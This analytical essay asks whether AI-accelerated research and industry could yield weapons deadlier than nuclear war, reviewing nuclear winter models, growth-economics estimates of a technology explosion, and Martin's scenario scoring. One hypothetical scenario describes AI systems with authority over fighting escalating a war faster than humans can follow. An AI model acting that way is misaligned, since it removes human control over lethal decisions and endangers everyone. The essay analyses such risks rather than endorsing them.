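# Whether AI-era weapons could make a great-power war deadlier than nuclear war

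## What nuclear war would do and what would count as deadlier

A great-power war is a direct war between two or more of the militarily strongest states, such as the United States, China and Russia. The last one, the Second World War, killed about 66 million people and was probably the deadliest catastrophe in history, according to *Great power conflict*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Since 1945, the worst war anyone has had to plan for has been a nuclear one.

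Some researchers think that artificial intelligence could change this. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, which is often called a technology explosion. This progress would produce new weapons as well as new medicines. The dangers they list include biological weapons, drone swarms (many uncrewed vehicles that coordinate towards a shared objective), nanotechnology, and technologies that nobody has yet anticipated in any detail.

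To judge whether any of these weapons could make a great-power war deadlier than a nuclear war, we need an estimate of how many people a nuclear war would kill and a definition of "deadlier". Scientists' estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, and "deadlier" could mean at least three things.

### Three meanings of "deadlier"

Calling one weapon deadlier than another can mean three things. The first is that it would kill more people on average, which is a comparison of expected deaths, the sum of each possible death toll multiplied by its probability. The second is that its worst case is worse, as measured by the death toll that only one use in a hundred would reach or exceed. The third is that it has greater extinction potential, which is the chance that the weapon, once used at full scale, leads to the death of every human.

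These can come apart completely. Imagine three weapons in a world of 8 billion people. The numbers are invented.

| Weapon | Result of full-scale use | Expected deaths | Toll in the worst 1 use in 100 | Extinction potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always kills 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion | 0 |
| B | Kills 100 million in 98 uses out of 100, and 6 billion in the other 2 | 218 million | 6 billion | 0 |
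| C | Kills 100 million in 999 uses out of 1,000, and everyone in the remaining 1 | 108 million | 100 million | 0.1% |

Each weapon is the deadliest on a different measure. Weapon C looks the mildest on the first two, but it is the only one that could kill everyone. That small chance adds just 8 million to its expected deaths.

Extinction adds little to the average, but it is usually treated separately because it also rules out everyone who would have lived later. Researchers who give weight to future generations use the term "existential catastrophe", which covers human extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In a world of 8 billion, a war that kills everyone causes 80 million more deaths than one that kills 99% of people, a difference that is minor on the first measure but decisive on the third.

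So evidence for one claim does not establish the others. For example, showing that a weapon would kill a billion people does not show that it could kill the last million survivors.

### Today's arsenals and the immediate dead

Nine states have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these are in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest are retired and awaiting dismantling. About 4,012 are deployed with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 are on high alert. Nearly all the warheads on high alert are Russian or American.

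Russia and the United States have most of the world's nuclear warheads. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a tally that the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date, lists about 5,420 for Russia, 5,042 for the United States, 620 for China, 370 for France, and 735 for the other five nuclear-armed states combined. These figures are estimates because most of the governments reveal almost nothing about their arsenals.

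Cold War arsenals peaked at roughly 70,300 warheads in 1986 (64,000 according to 80,000 Hours), about six times today's total. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. Usable stockpiles have begun to grow again, by about 130 warheads on Kristensen and Korda's estimates for 2025. New START, the treaty that limited Russian and American strategic arms, expired in February 2026 with no replacement. AI-era industry might produce much larger arsenals.

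80,000 Hours estimates that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill tens of millions of people within hours, and many more in the following days and months. Xia and colleagues (2022), a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers, used a much larger figure of 360 million immediate deaths. In their scenario, 4,400 warheads, each with a yield of 100 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT), hit urban targets in seven countries, including China, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom.

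The main official review of the subject is *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress requested from the National Academies, the bodies that advise the US government on science. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than in the modellers' scenario. The committee that wrote it assumed that a state would fire about half of its stockpile and hold the rest back against other countries. The number fired then depends heavily on which warheads count as the stockpile. Half of all the usable Russian and American warheads is about 4,050, close to the modellers' scenario, while half of the deployed ones is about 1,780, close to the Academies'.

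The death toll also depends on the targets, because a warhead that lands on a missile silo in open country kills far fewer people than one that lands on a city. The Academies' committee asked for future scenarios with a realistic mix of urban and non-urban targets. The figure of 360 million is best read as the high end for immediate deaths from blast and heat, and it excludes later deaths from radioactive fallout.

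### From burning cities to famine

The much larger death tolls come from hunger. Nuclear winter is global cooling and crop failure caused by soot that burning cities send into the upper atmosphere. Scientists first warned of it in the 1980s, and they disagree about particular steps in the process.

A nuclear explosion gives off a pulse of heat that can ignite materials kilometres away. The blast wave follows, wrecking buildings and starting more fires, although it can also blow out flames that the heat has just lit. If a district holds enough fuel and the weather is favourable, the separate fires may merge into a firestorm, a mass fire that drives a strong column of hot air upwards. With less fuel, the wind tends to push the fire forward in a line.

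How long the soot lasts depends on how high it rises. In the troposphere, the lower layer of the atmosphere where weather happens, rain and settling remove smoke within days or weeks. In the stratosphere above it, the air gets warmer with height, which suppresses vertical mixing, so soot that reaches this layer can stay for years. Sunlight also heats the dark particles, which warm the air around them and make it rise further. Smoke from the Canadian wildfires of 2017 and the Australian wildfires of 2019 and 2020 provided a small natural test of this heating effect. It climbed high into the stratosphere and travelled around the world for months. Those fires put up at most 0.02 teragrams of soot (a teragram is a million tonnes), while the scenarios for nuclear war range from 5 to 150 teragrams.

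Once soot has spread around the globe, it blocks sunlight, which cools the land quickly and the oceans more slowly. Rainfall patterns change within about two weeks. Smoke and nitrogen oxides also destroy stratospheric ozone, so more ultraviolet light reaches the ground as the smoke clears.

Cold would harm crops more than anything else. They would ripen late, or frost and low temperatures would stop them from ripening at all. Losses would be greatest at high northern latitudes, where several big grain exporters are, and those countries would probably stop exporting. Stored food would cover much of the first year, and the hunger would come after that.

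### How many would starve

The death tolls cited most often in this debate are more than 2 billion for a nuclear war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion for one between the United States and Russia. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes and their likelihood, takes both figures from Xia and colleagues. They ran a climate model with six different amounts of soot, used the resulting weather to model crops and fisheries, and estimated how many people each country could feed from its own production.

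| Soot in the stratosphere (teragrams) | War assumed | Warheads on urban targets | Deaths from the explosions | People without food at the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
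| 47 | India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | United States–Russia and allies | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the 5-teragram case, the average temperature over the world's cropland drops by as much as 1.5 °C, and calories from the main crops fall by 7%. The 7% decline is larger than any fall in global yields since records began in 1961. In the 150-teragram case, the temperature drops by up to 14.8 °C, and crop calories are down by about 90% three to four years after the war. Even if people eat half the grain that would have gone to livestock, the food available in the United States, Russia and China falls by about 99% in the second year.

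The last column of the table needs careful reading because it assumes that all international food trade stops, and that every government distributes its food to keep as many people as possible at a survivable weight and gives the others nothing. It also assumes that half of the grain usually fed to livestock goes to people, that farmers do not switch to hardier crops, and that nobody makes food in new ways.

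The numbers depend heavily on those assumptions. In the 47-teragram case, which leaves 2.5 billion people without food, the modeled world still grows enough for everyone if all feed grain goes to people, households waste nothing, and countries share equally. It would be risky to count on that after a nuclear war, but it means that most of the famine in the middle rows results from how food is distributed. In the bottom row, at 150 teragrams, the world has too little food however people divide it.

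The calculation also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, ruined infrastructure, radioactive contamination of farmland and ultraviolet damage to crops, all of which would make the outcome worse.

### The dispute over soot

All of these results assume that a given quantity of soot has already reached the stratosphere. Reisner and colleagues (2018), from the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, challenged that assumption. According to *Extinction of the human species*, they predict that the fires would generate less soot and disperse less of it, with milder consequences. They simulated a regional exchange, so applying their result to a war between the United States and Russia requires extrapolation.

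How much a nuclear war would cool the climate depends mainly on how bombed cities burn. A dense city that burns as a firestorm could lift soot above the weather. If the fires instead advance as a front, or if rain inside the smoke column washes out most of the particles, the soot stays low and is gone within weeks. There would then be little cooling or crop loss, and the quality of the climate model would hardly matter.

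The National Academies' review assessed how well scientists understand each step and did not try to settle this question. The committee ran no models of its own and gave no outcomes for its four scenarios, which involve 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and a single one. It rated the simulation of the climate itself as relatively robust. Understanding of the fires, of ecosystems and of how people would respond is much weaker, and the uncertainties accumulate from one step to the next.

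So the Los Alamos objection concerns one of the steps scientists understand least. Old city fires may be a poor guide to fires in modern cities, which contain different materials. Nobody knows how collapsed buildings burn compared with standing ones, or how much soot rain would remove. The mix of soot and other carbon compounds in the smoke is also uncertain, and it affects how high the smoke rises and how long it lasts. The committee recommended that several modelling groups run the same cases and compare results, as climate scientists have long done for global warming.

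The darkest scenarios have drawn some criticism. The wars that seem plausible today involve far fewer warheads than those assumed in the studies of the 1980s. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reported that, at the study's launch, the Academies urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes". This advice does not mean that nuclear winter would be mild, and the committee also named harms that existing models neglect. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), an article on the Academies' review, rightly says in its subtitle that scientists are divided.

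*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), the newest modelling, uses existing simulations with 5 and 150 teragrams of soot to estimate how ozone loss would affect people's health. It finds a significantly higher risk of sunburn in the peak years, especially for people with lighter skin, and estimates extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. This adds a harm to the list, but the paper assumes those amounts of soot and so does not help resolve the dispute over whether a war would produce that much.

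A war between the United States and Russia could produce 150 teragrams of soot, a result near the bad end of the range. That would require thousands of warheads to hit cities and the fires to lift soot efficiently. Both conditions are uncertain, but nobody has ruled either out.

### Why billions of deaths need not mean extinction

If the worst row of the table is correct, 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the modeled countries in 2010 would have no food by the end of the second year. Roughly 1.4 billion would still have food, minus those the explosions killed. This would be the greatest disaster in human history, but about as many people would survive as were alive in the nineteenth century.

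Geography explains much of this. All the detonations in the Academies' scenarios are in the Northern Hemisphere. In the model, Australia can still feed itself at 150 teragrams, because wheat provides almost half its calories once trade stops and grows there as well as before or only slightly worse. New Zealand is also less affected than most countries. Both would probably receive large numbers of refugees. The cooling would be severe for several years and then fade over a decade or somewhat more.

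People would also adapt in ways that the famine model leaves out. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines which combination of hardy crops would best feed New Zealand through a nuclear winter. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines whether survivors in the 150-teragram case could put together balanced diets from foods that cope with low sunlight. Both studies are theoretical and have large uncertainties, including the state of industry and trade after the war, so they can't show that billions would be saved. Avoiding extinction would take less, because only some communities would need to feed themselves, and a catastrophe that killed 99.9% of people would still leave 8 million alive.

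This is why analysts who think nuclear war could kill billions can still consider extinction very unlikely. *Extinction of the human species* describes a nuclear war as unlikely to cause extinction directly. 80,000 Hours, which accepts that such a war could kill billions, estimates the direct risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear weapons at around 0.01% over the next hundred years. It attributes perhaps half of that risk to escalation through a major conflict.

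This number is for existential catastrophe, which includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so the risk of extinction alone must be even lower. It also accounts for the chance that no nuclear war happens, so the risk if one does happen is higher, though still small.

The strongest reason to doubt such a low figure is indirect harm. A starving and disorganised world might not survive a second disaster, and 80,000 Hours gives a catastrophic pandemic as an example. Harms that are survivable separately (cold, fallout, ultraviolet light, the loss of industry) could also be worse together than any model of one of them suggests, and no model has combined them all. Still, extinction would require the combination to wipe out every surviving group, including those where the cold was mildest, and nobody has described in convincing detail how that would happen.

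### How the soot estimate changes the answer

Whether a new weapon could be deadlier than nuclear war depends heavily on which of these estimates one accepts. If a war between the United States and Russia would leave 5.3 billion out of 6.7 billion people without food, another weapon would have to kill more than about four people in five to be deadlier, and very little could do that. If hardly any soot reaches the stratosphere, the toll would be closer to the 360 million immediate deaths, about one person in twenty, plus deaths from fallout and the collapse of trade. In that case, a weapon that killed one person in ten might well be deadlier.

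Most people should be somewhere in between. Someone who gives the severe winter a 50% chance, and counts only the immediate deaths if it doesn't happen, has an expected toll of about 2.9 billion for this war. Someone who gives it a 10% chance has an expected toll of about 860 million. A new weapon with an expected toll of a billion would therefore be deadlier than nuclear war by the second person's estimate and much less deadly by the first's, even if they agree about the weapon itself.

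The worst-case death toll depends far less than the average on how likely the severe winter is. Anyone who gives that winter more than a 1% chance, given this war, would still expect more than 5 billion deaths in the worst 1% of outcomes. The Los Alamos results are a reason to lower the average, but they would lower the worst case only if they were almost certain to be right for the larger war as well as the regional one.

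Extinction potential varies least with the severity of the nuclear winter. It is low if the winter is severe and lower if it is mild. Measured by expected deaths, the claim that AI-era weapons could be worse than nuclear ones might hold or fail depending on how cities burn, which has nothing to do with AI. A weapon would have to be able to reach nearly everybody to exceed even nuclear war's low extinction potential.

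### Four links between a weapon and extinction

A high extinction potential does not make a weapon a large risk if nobody ever builds it or uses it. It helps to split the path from a weapon to human extinction into four links: a great-power war starts, the weapon exists by then, someone uses it at scale, and its use kills everyone. The overall risk is the product of their probabilities, each taken on the assumption that the earlier links hold:

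P(extinction) = P(war) × P(weapon exists) × P(use at scale) × P(everyone dies)

The last factor is the extinction potential. Put the average death toll in its place and the product becomes expected deaths.

For nuclear weapons the second factor is 1, because they already exist. The 80,000 Hours figure for existential catastrophe by way of a major conflict is 0.005%, which we treat for simplicity as all extinction. If we assume, for illustration, a 30% chance of a great-power war over the century and a 20% chance that such a war leads to large-scale nuclear use, then the last factor, extinction potential, has to be about 1 in 1,200. A new weapon that has a 50% chance of existing when the war comes, and that states would then use at scale in 2% of such wars, would need an extinction potential of about 1 in 60 to create the same overall risk, which is twenty times as high.

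The factors in this chain also affect one another. A weapon that would kill its owner's population along with the enemy's gives the owner a strong reason not to use it, so a higher fourth factor may come with a lower third. The second can raise the first. 80,000 Hours points out that a state fearing a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI may strike early. Disasters can also happen outside this chain. Soviet research facilities accidentally released biological agents during the Cold War, killing dozens of people, with no war under way and no order to use them.

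## The view that AI-driven research would produce weapons worse than nuclear ones

The most developed argument that someone would invent a weapon worse than a nuclear one comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought. They start from the technology explosion as a whole rather than from any particular weapon.

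Proponents of this view cite the last hundred years as a precedent. Research between 1925 and 2025 produced penicillin and the internet, but also jet aircraft and the atomic bomb. The destructive power of the world's explosives grew about ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s, because of nuclear weapons. If history had run at ten times its real speed, the first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

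### Why AI would speed up research

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the research effort AI systems could supply is growing about 25-fold a year. This is because the computing power available to run the systems grows about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it does about ten times as much work as the year before. While AI does only a small share of research, this growth barely affects the total. It would start to dominate once AI reached parity, the point at which AI systems contribute as much research effort as all human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades.

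They then estimate how fast AI research effort would keep growing. In their conservative scenario, power shortages have stopped training runs from getting any larger, and AI doesn't improve its own software in a self-reinforcing way. Better algorithms still multiply research effort by 2.5 each year, and extra computing power doubles it. Effort therefore grows 5-fold a year, or about ten-million-fold over ten years (5^10). (One passage in the paper gives ten billion for this scenario, but the paper's own table and growth rate imply ten million.) In the aggressive scenario, effort grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred-trillion-fold over the decade.

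### How much research a century of progress takes

Ten million times the effort would not make technology advance ten million times as fast. The model that MacAskill and Moorhouse borrow from growth economics includes two kinds of diminishing returns. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further advance takes more work. Economists call this "fishing out". People working at the same time also duplicate one another's results, which goes by the name of "stepping on toes". In symbols:

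growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is total research effort, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ represents stepping on toes and is set at 0.75, so a hundred times the research effort in a year achieves only about thirty times as much. The exponent β represents fishing out, and its value of 2.4 comes from estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues for 1930 to 2015. Over roughly that period, the effective number of researchers grew about twentyfold while the pace of progress stayed about the same.

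If research effort (S) grows steadily, the growth rate of technology (A) settles at λ/β times that of S. With S growing 4% a year, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, technology improves by 1.25% a year. A "century of progress" therefore means a hundred years of growth at that rate, which multiplies A by about 3.5.

To fit that into a decade, technology has to advance ten times as fast. Because of stepping on toes, this requires effort to jump at the start to 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5 times its original level. Because of fishing out, effort then has to grow by 40% a year instead of the usual 4% to hold that speed. Ten years of that growth multiplies effort by about 29, for a total increase of roughly 620 times (21.5 × 29). If effort climbs smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it has to double about every year, reaching around a thousand times its original level.

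The conservative scenario provides a ten-million-fold increase, which is enough, according to the paper, for more than three hundred years of progress in the decade. The conclusion also holds under a more pessimistic assumption about duplication. If we lower λ to 0.5, roughly the bottom of the range the paper's sources support, and adjust β to fit the same historical growth, the requirement rises to only about 2,900-fold.

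### Laboratories and slow experiments

So far the model treats research as if it were all thinking. Real research also needs equipment, technicians, and time for experiments to finish, and AI does not automatically supply more of any of these. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the point and rework the calculation, splitting research effort into cognitive work, C, and physical inputs, P:

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

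The 0.7 is labour's share of research spending. If P doesn't grow at all, cognitive effort has to jump about 80-fold at the start and then grow about 57% a year, for a total increase of about 7,400-fold over the decade. The paper rounds this up to 10,000-fold to be cautious, which is still only a thousandth of what the conservative scenario supplies.

This formula favours fast progress in one respect, because it lets enough thinking make up for any shortage of equipment. If some experiments have to happen one after another, extra researchers eventually have nothing useful to do. A footnote in the paper, which credits the economist Phil Trammell, gives a version in which the speed of progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-millionfold increase in effort then raises growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, and according to the footnote the case for a century in a decade "no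 longer seems clear". The case is weaker than the 19.6% suggests, because growth reaches that rate only at the end of the decade. If effort rises steadily, growth averages about 10.6% a year, which amounts to roughly seventy years of progress at the original rate. This version also leaves out "fishing out", the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find.

They give three replies to the worry about bottlenecks. First, they argue that overall progress depends on the average field, so a few slow fields can't hold everything back. Second, abundant AI labour would make far better use of existing laboratories, since it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to planning the most informative experiments. Firms would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories and later to staff them with robots. Third, they expect AI researchers to have abilities that people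 lack, such as expertise in many fields at once. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

The reply about better experiments seems to us the strongest, because it explains how the physical side of research could grow too. How much weight it deserves depends on how much of the waiting in science better planning could remove, which nobody has measured.

### How far AI has automated research so far

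When MacAskill and Moorhouse published in March 2025, the length of machine-learning task that AI could generally complete was doubling about every seven months. The pace has since increased: METR, which made that measurement, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gave a little over four months for a stricter version of the measure.

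AI also does a real share of AI research now. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

None of this yet amounts to the self-reinforcing loop of the aggressive scenario. Such a loop continues only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance, and the paper gives that roughly even odds. If the loop had begun, we would expect overall AI progress to be accelerating. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, close to its earlier estimate of 15. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested the quality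 of AI research directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, giving AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

The conservative scenario requires AI to reach parity and then keep getting cheaper and more numerous, but it doesn't require the loop. Evidence from 2026 makes parity look nearer than it did a year earlier, though people still seem to be needed to choose good questions and judge results.

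### From faster research to deadlier weapons

Even if the century of progress does arrive, the growth model doesn't imply that it would include a weapon worse than a nuclear one. The model's A term measures how much an economy can produce from given inputs, and destructive power doesn't appear in the equation.

The reply about averages widens this gap. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the world could have its century of progress even if medicine and high-energy physics made none, provided that mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced fast enough. That may be so, but progress concentrated in those fields would yield few new bombs. It would favour weapons that depend on software or biology over those that depend on new materials, large machines or slow tests.

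After someone thinks of a new weapon, engineers still have to build and test prototypes, and factories have to mass-produce it. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a study for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case outcomes from AI, Martin (2024) says that systems such as drone swarms usually take about 15 years to go from concept to mass production. He considers what would happen if AI cut this to one year. The time needed to build factories limits how much AI could shorten the process. High-tech plants take one to three years to build, and the fastest example in MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, Tesla's factory in Shanghai, took ten months. Such delays would set a new weapon back by years, but it could still arrive within a ten-year technology explosion.

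History gives the argument only modest support. Of the many new weapons developed in the last century, only the nuclear bomb made it possible to kill hundreds of millions of people in a day. This shows that such a jump can happen, but it is weak evidence that the next century of technology will bring another. Nuclear reactions release millions of times as much energy per kilogram as chemical explosives, and physicists know of no energy source that exceeds nuclear reactions by close to the same factor.

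A weapon deadlier than today's arsenals would probably have to copy itself, as a pathogen does, target people individually, as drones might, or exist in far greater numbers, rather than just produce a bigger explosion.

### Nuclear arsenals multiplied by automated industry

Producing weapons in greater numbers requires the least new science. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to lead to an industrial explosion, in which robots and automated factories build more of themselves and physical production grows very fast. At present, extra machines are of limited use without extra workers to run them, but robots that could do nearly all skilled manual work would remove that limit.

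They estimate the speed in two ways. In the first, they assume that a set of automated factories can build an equal set in two years, and that three-quarters of the factories do this while the rest make other goods. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years, doubling about every two and a half years. The second estimate is based on wages. A robot that works almost around the clock works about five times as many hours as an employee, so a robot that takes over a $50,000 job could earn its owner $250,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, it pays for itself in under six months, and the owner can buy another. Growth might eventually be faster still. They point out that fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week, but acknowledge that the need for planning approval could slow factory growth.

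A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, which is 25 years at the factory rate and five years at the robot rate. A shortage of materials might slow this growth. By the paper's figures, raising the world's energy supply a hundredfold with solar power would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, around three times all known and estimated deposits. The paper predicts that better mining or substitutes will fill the gap.

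If warheads also multiplied a thousandfold, today's 12,187 would become about 12 million. This would require no new physics. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely with today's arsenals but much more likely with arsenals that are orders of magnitude bigger. Their view of today's arsenals is closer to that of the Los Alamos scientists than to that of Xia and colleagues.

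We agree that it would be more likely, but the death toll would not rise in proportion to the number of warheads. The scenario with 5.3 billion people left without food already involves 4,400 warheads on urban targets, and extra warheads could not burn the same cities again. Millions more would mainly make it possible to hit small towns, and countries such as Australia and New Zealand that might otherwise still feed themselves. This would make a nuclear war more likely to cause extinction, but only if someone chose to attack places that had little or nothing to do with the war.

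Governments have dismantled most of the warheads they had in 1986, so a lack of factories is not what limits arsenals today. Cheaper production alone would not give a government a reason to want millions of warheads. A rival's missile defence might, since one way to overcome better defences is to build more missiles.

Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in every existing warhead, also constrains warhead production, and arms control relies heavily on monitoring it. Martin raises the possibility of pure-fusion weapons, which would need no fissile material, so factories could produce them like any other munition. Nobody has shown that such a weapon can work, so this part of the nuclear case is conjecture.

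### Atomically precise manufacturing and weapons in space

Atomically precise manufacturing means building objects by guiding reactive molecules into precise positions. The hoped-for machine would work like a printer and could make almost any stable structure, including computer chips and medicines. MacAskill and Moorhouse list it among the dangers because the same machine could make the other weapons they worry about, and perhaps new ones, such as self-copying machines with no natural predators.

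At least some forms of the technology are possible, since every living cell contains molecular machinery that assembles proteins from genetic instructions, and bacteria copy themselves. A general-purpose printer would have to do far more. Cells build a limited range of materials under narrow conditions, and no one has demonstrated a machine that can assemble arbitrary structures in the same way. It is also conjecture whether an artificial replicator could find the energy and raw materials it would need in the wild, in competition with organisms that have been evolving for billions of years.

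The two authors expect nanotechnology to come late in a technology explosion, so they see limited value in preparing for it now. If they are right about the timing, much more capable AI would be available by then to help with defences.

The physics of space-based weapons is familiar, and the doubts are about engineering and motive. An object falling from low orbit carries only about seven times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, even before the atmosphere slows it down, so ordinary bombardment from orbit would be far weaker than a nuclear attack. Martin's "wild cards" include steering an asteroid towards the Earth, and a large enough one could do more damage than a nuclear war. But moving such an asteroid is far beyond any existing spacecraft. It could also take years to arrive and would devastate the attacker's country along with everyone else's, so it is hard to see why a government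 at war would use one.

### Weapons that win wars without killing more people

Some well-known warnings about AI and new weapons are about one country gaining dominance, not about weapons worse than nuclear ones. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre and Predd, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, puts "wonder weapons" first among its five problems, meaning a capability that appears suddenly and gives one country a decisive military advantage. One of its examples is a cyberattack so effective that the victim can't strike back in kind. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses "superweapons" similarly, for AI-enabled capabilities that could give one state a monopoly on power.

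A weapon could decide a war without killing many people. For example, a country that could switch off its enemy's command systems might win with fewer deaths than any conventional campaign would cause. The greater danger, described by 80,000 Hours, is that a fearful rival strikes early. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of missile defence, since a nuclear-armed state with a truly effective shield could attack without fear of retaliation.

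Wonder weapons could make a great-power war more likely to start, and more likely to turn nuclear, without changing how many people nuclear weapons kill. The deaths in such a war would come from the nuclear weapons we already have. The added risk is a good reason to worry about AI and war, but it doesn't support the claim that AI would produce something deadlier than a nuclear arsenal.

### The "60 Second War"

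Martin describes one way a war could become deadlier than a nuclear one. In his story, the United States and China each believe that a lead of a few months in AI could bring absolute dominance. Automated research produces new weapons, and automated industry mass-produces them almost as soon as they are designed. Most of these weapons favour the attacker, so neither side can be sure that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. As a last deterrent, both build engineered pathogens or self-copying nanotechnology. China then invades Taiwan, the United States intervenes, and AI systems with authority over the fighting escalate faster than people can follow. The survivors are too few and scattered for the population to sustain itself.

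Martin gives this story 4 out of 10 for plausibility and 9 out of 10 for severity, where 10 would mean a certain existential catastrophe. He says the scores rest on "initial intuition and judgement". The plausibility score assumes that AI has already transformed the world, and it is not a 40% probability. The severity score is even less informative, because he makes the war far worse than a nuclear one "by specification", so the story is not evidence that such weapons are possible.

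In another of his stories, a fault in an AI warning system sets off a nuclear war between NATO and Russia, with no weapons much worse than today's. He scores it 5 for plausibility and 7 for severity. So he finds a war with familiar weapons slightly more plausible than one with new weapons, mostly because it requires fewer inventions. The 7 is hard to reconcile with the very low estimates of existential risk from nuclear war in the previous section, which suggests that his scale works better as a ranking than as a measure of probability. Martin regards the decision to build and use weapons as senseless as the new ones as the most contentious part of the "60 Second War".

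### Eight technologies and nine questions

The more useful part of Martin's study is a comparison of eight military technologies that AI might improve. He asks the same nine questions about each:

1. Will AI be capable of the intellectual work soon?
2. Will that happen before AI can do most things people can?
3. Can AI automate the research?
4. Can developers manage without advances in hardware?
5. If they can't, is it possible to automate production?
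6. Are treaties and political opposition too weak to stop development?
7. Is there a lack of effective countermeasures?
8. Would the technology start a war or escalate one?
9. Would its use be more destructive than a nuclear war?

A "yes" always indicates more danger. The table gives his rough timing, the main practical obstacle he identifies, and his answer to the ninth question.

| Technology | When, from the time of writing | Main practical obstacle | More destructive than nuclear war? |
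|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | Within 5 years | Specialised equipment and physical experiments | Potentially yes |
| Cyberattacks | Within 5 years | Well-defended targets | No, unless the world is very heavily automated |
| Faster weapons research | More than 5 years | Robotics and physical testing | Probably not in itself |
| More effective autonomous weapons | More than 5 years | Production in huge numbers | Possible but unlikely |
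| AI in strategic command | More than 5 years | Reluctance to hand over control | Probably not |
| Improved nuclear weapons | 10 to 30 years | Complex and hazardous production | Plausibly, if total explosive power rises |
| Nanotechnology | 10 to 30 years | New science and precise manufacturing | Yes, plausibly far worse |
| Orbital weapons and other wild cards | 10 to 30 years | Hardware that works in space | Yes, plausibly far worse |

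Half of the technologies get some form of "yes" in the last column, and three of those four are the ones he expects to arrive last. An AI-driven technology explosion would have to overcome the same obstacles that make them distant, such as new science and difficult manufacturing. His "far worse" for nanotechnology and orbital weapons describes what they might do if they existed and worked, which remains conjecture.

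These are one researcher's judgements, and Martin says his 72 separate questions show how uncertain the subject is. He also lists developments that would change the order. Faster progress in robotics would bring forward autonomous weapons and perhaps new nuclear and orbital ones, while a shortage of good biological data would delay AI-designed pathogens.

For now, though, engineered pathogens are the only entry in his table with both an early date and a possible death toll above that of a nuclear war. They do not require factories that build themselves or any new physics.

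## The view that engineered pathogens could exceed nuclear war

Many researchers think biology is the most likely source of a weapon worse than a nuclear arsenal because a contagious agent, unlike a warhead, multiplies after its release. It can keep killing as long as there are new people to infect, including in countries that nobody attacked. 80,000 Hours adds that better biotechnology will probably make bioweapons cheaper, so a state might get the deterrent effect of nuclear weapons for much less money. It also says foreign governments seem to find biological programmes harder to monitor than nuclear ones.

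### Why the size of the arsenal matters so little

The direct deaths from a stock of bombs cannot exceed the number of bombs multiplied by the deaths each one causes. A state needs more bombs or bigger ones to kill many more people this way.

The deaths from a contagious disease depend instead on how it spreads. Epidemiologists use the basic reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. In the simplest model, everyone mixes freely and nobody changes their behaviour. The share of people who eventually catch the disease, z, then satisfies

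z = 1 − e^(−R × z)

If each case infects two others (R = 2), about 80% of people catch the disease, and with R = 3, about 94% do. Multiplying the share infected by the share of cases that are fatal gives the share of the population that dies. This calculation doesn't depend on how many people the original attack infected. With R = 2, repeated doubling takes 33 rounds of infection to get from one case to 8 billion, and 23 rounds from a thousand cases. Real growth would slow well before then, but an attack that infected a thousand times as many people would still be only about ten rounds ahead.

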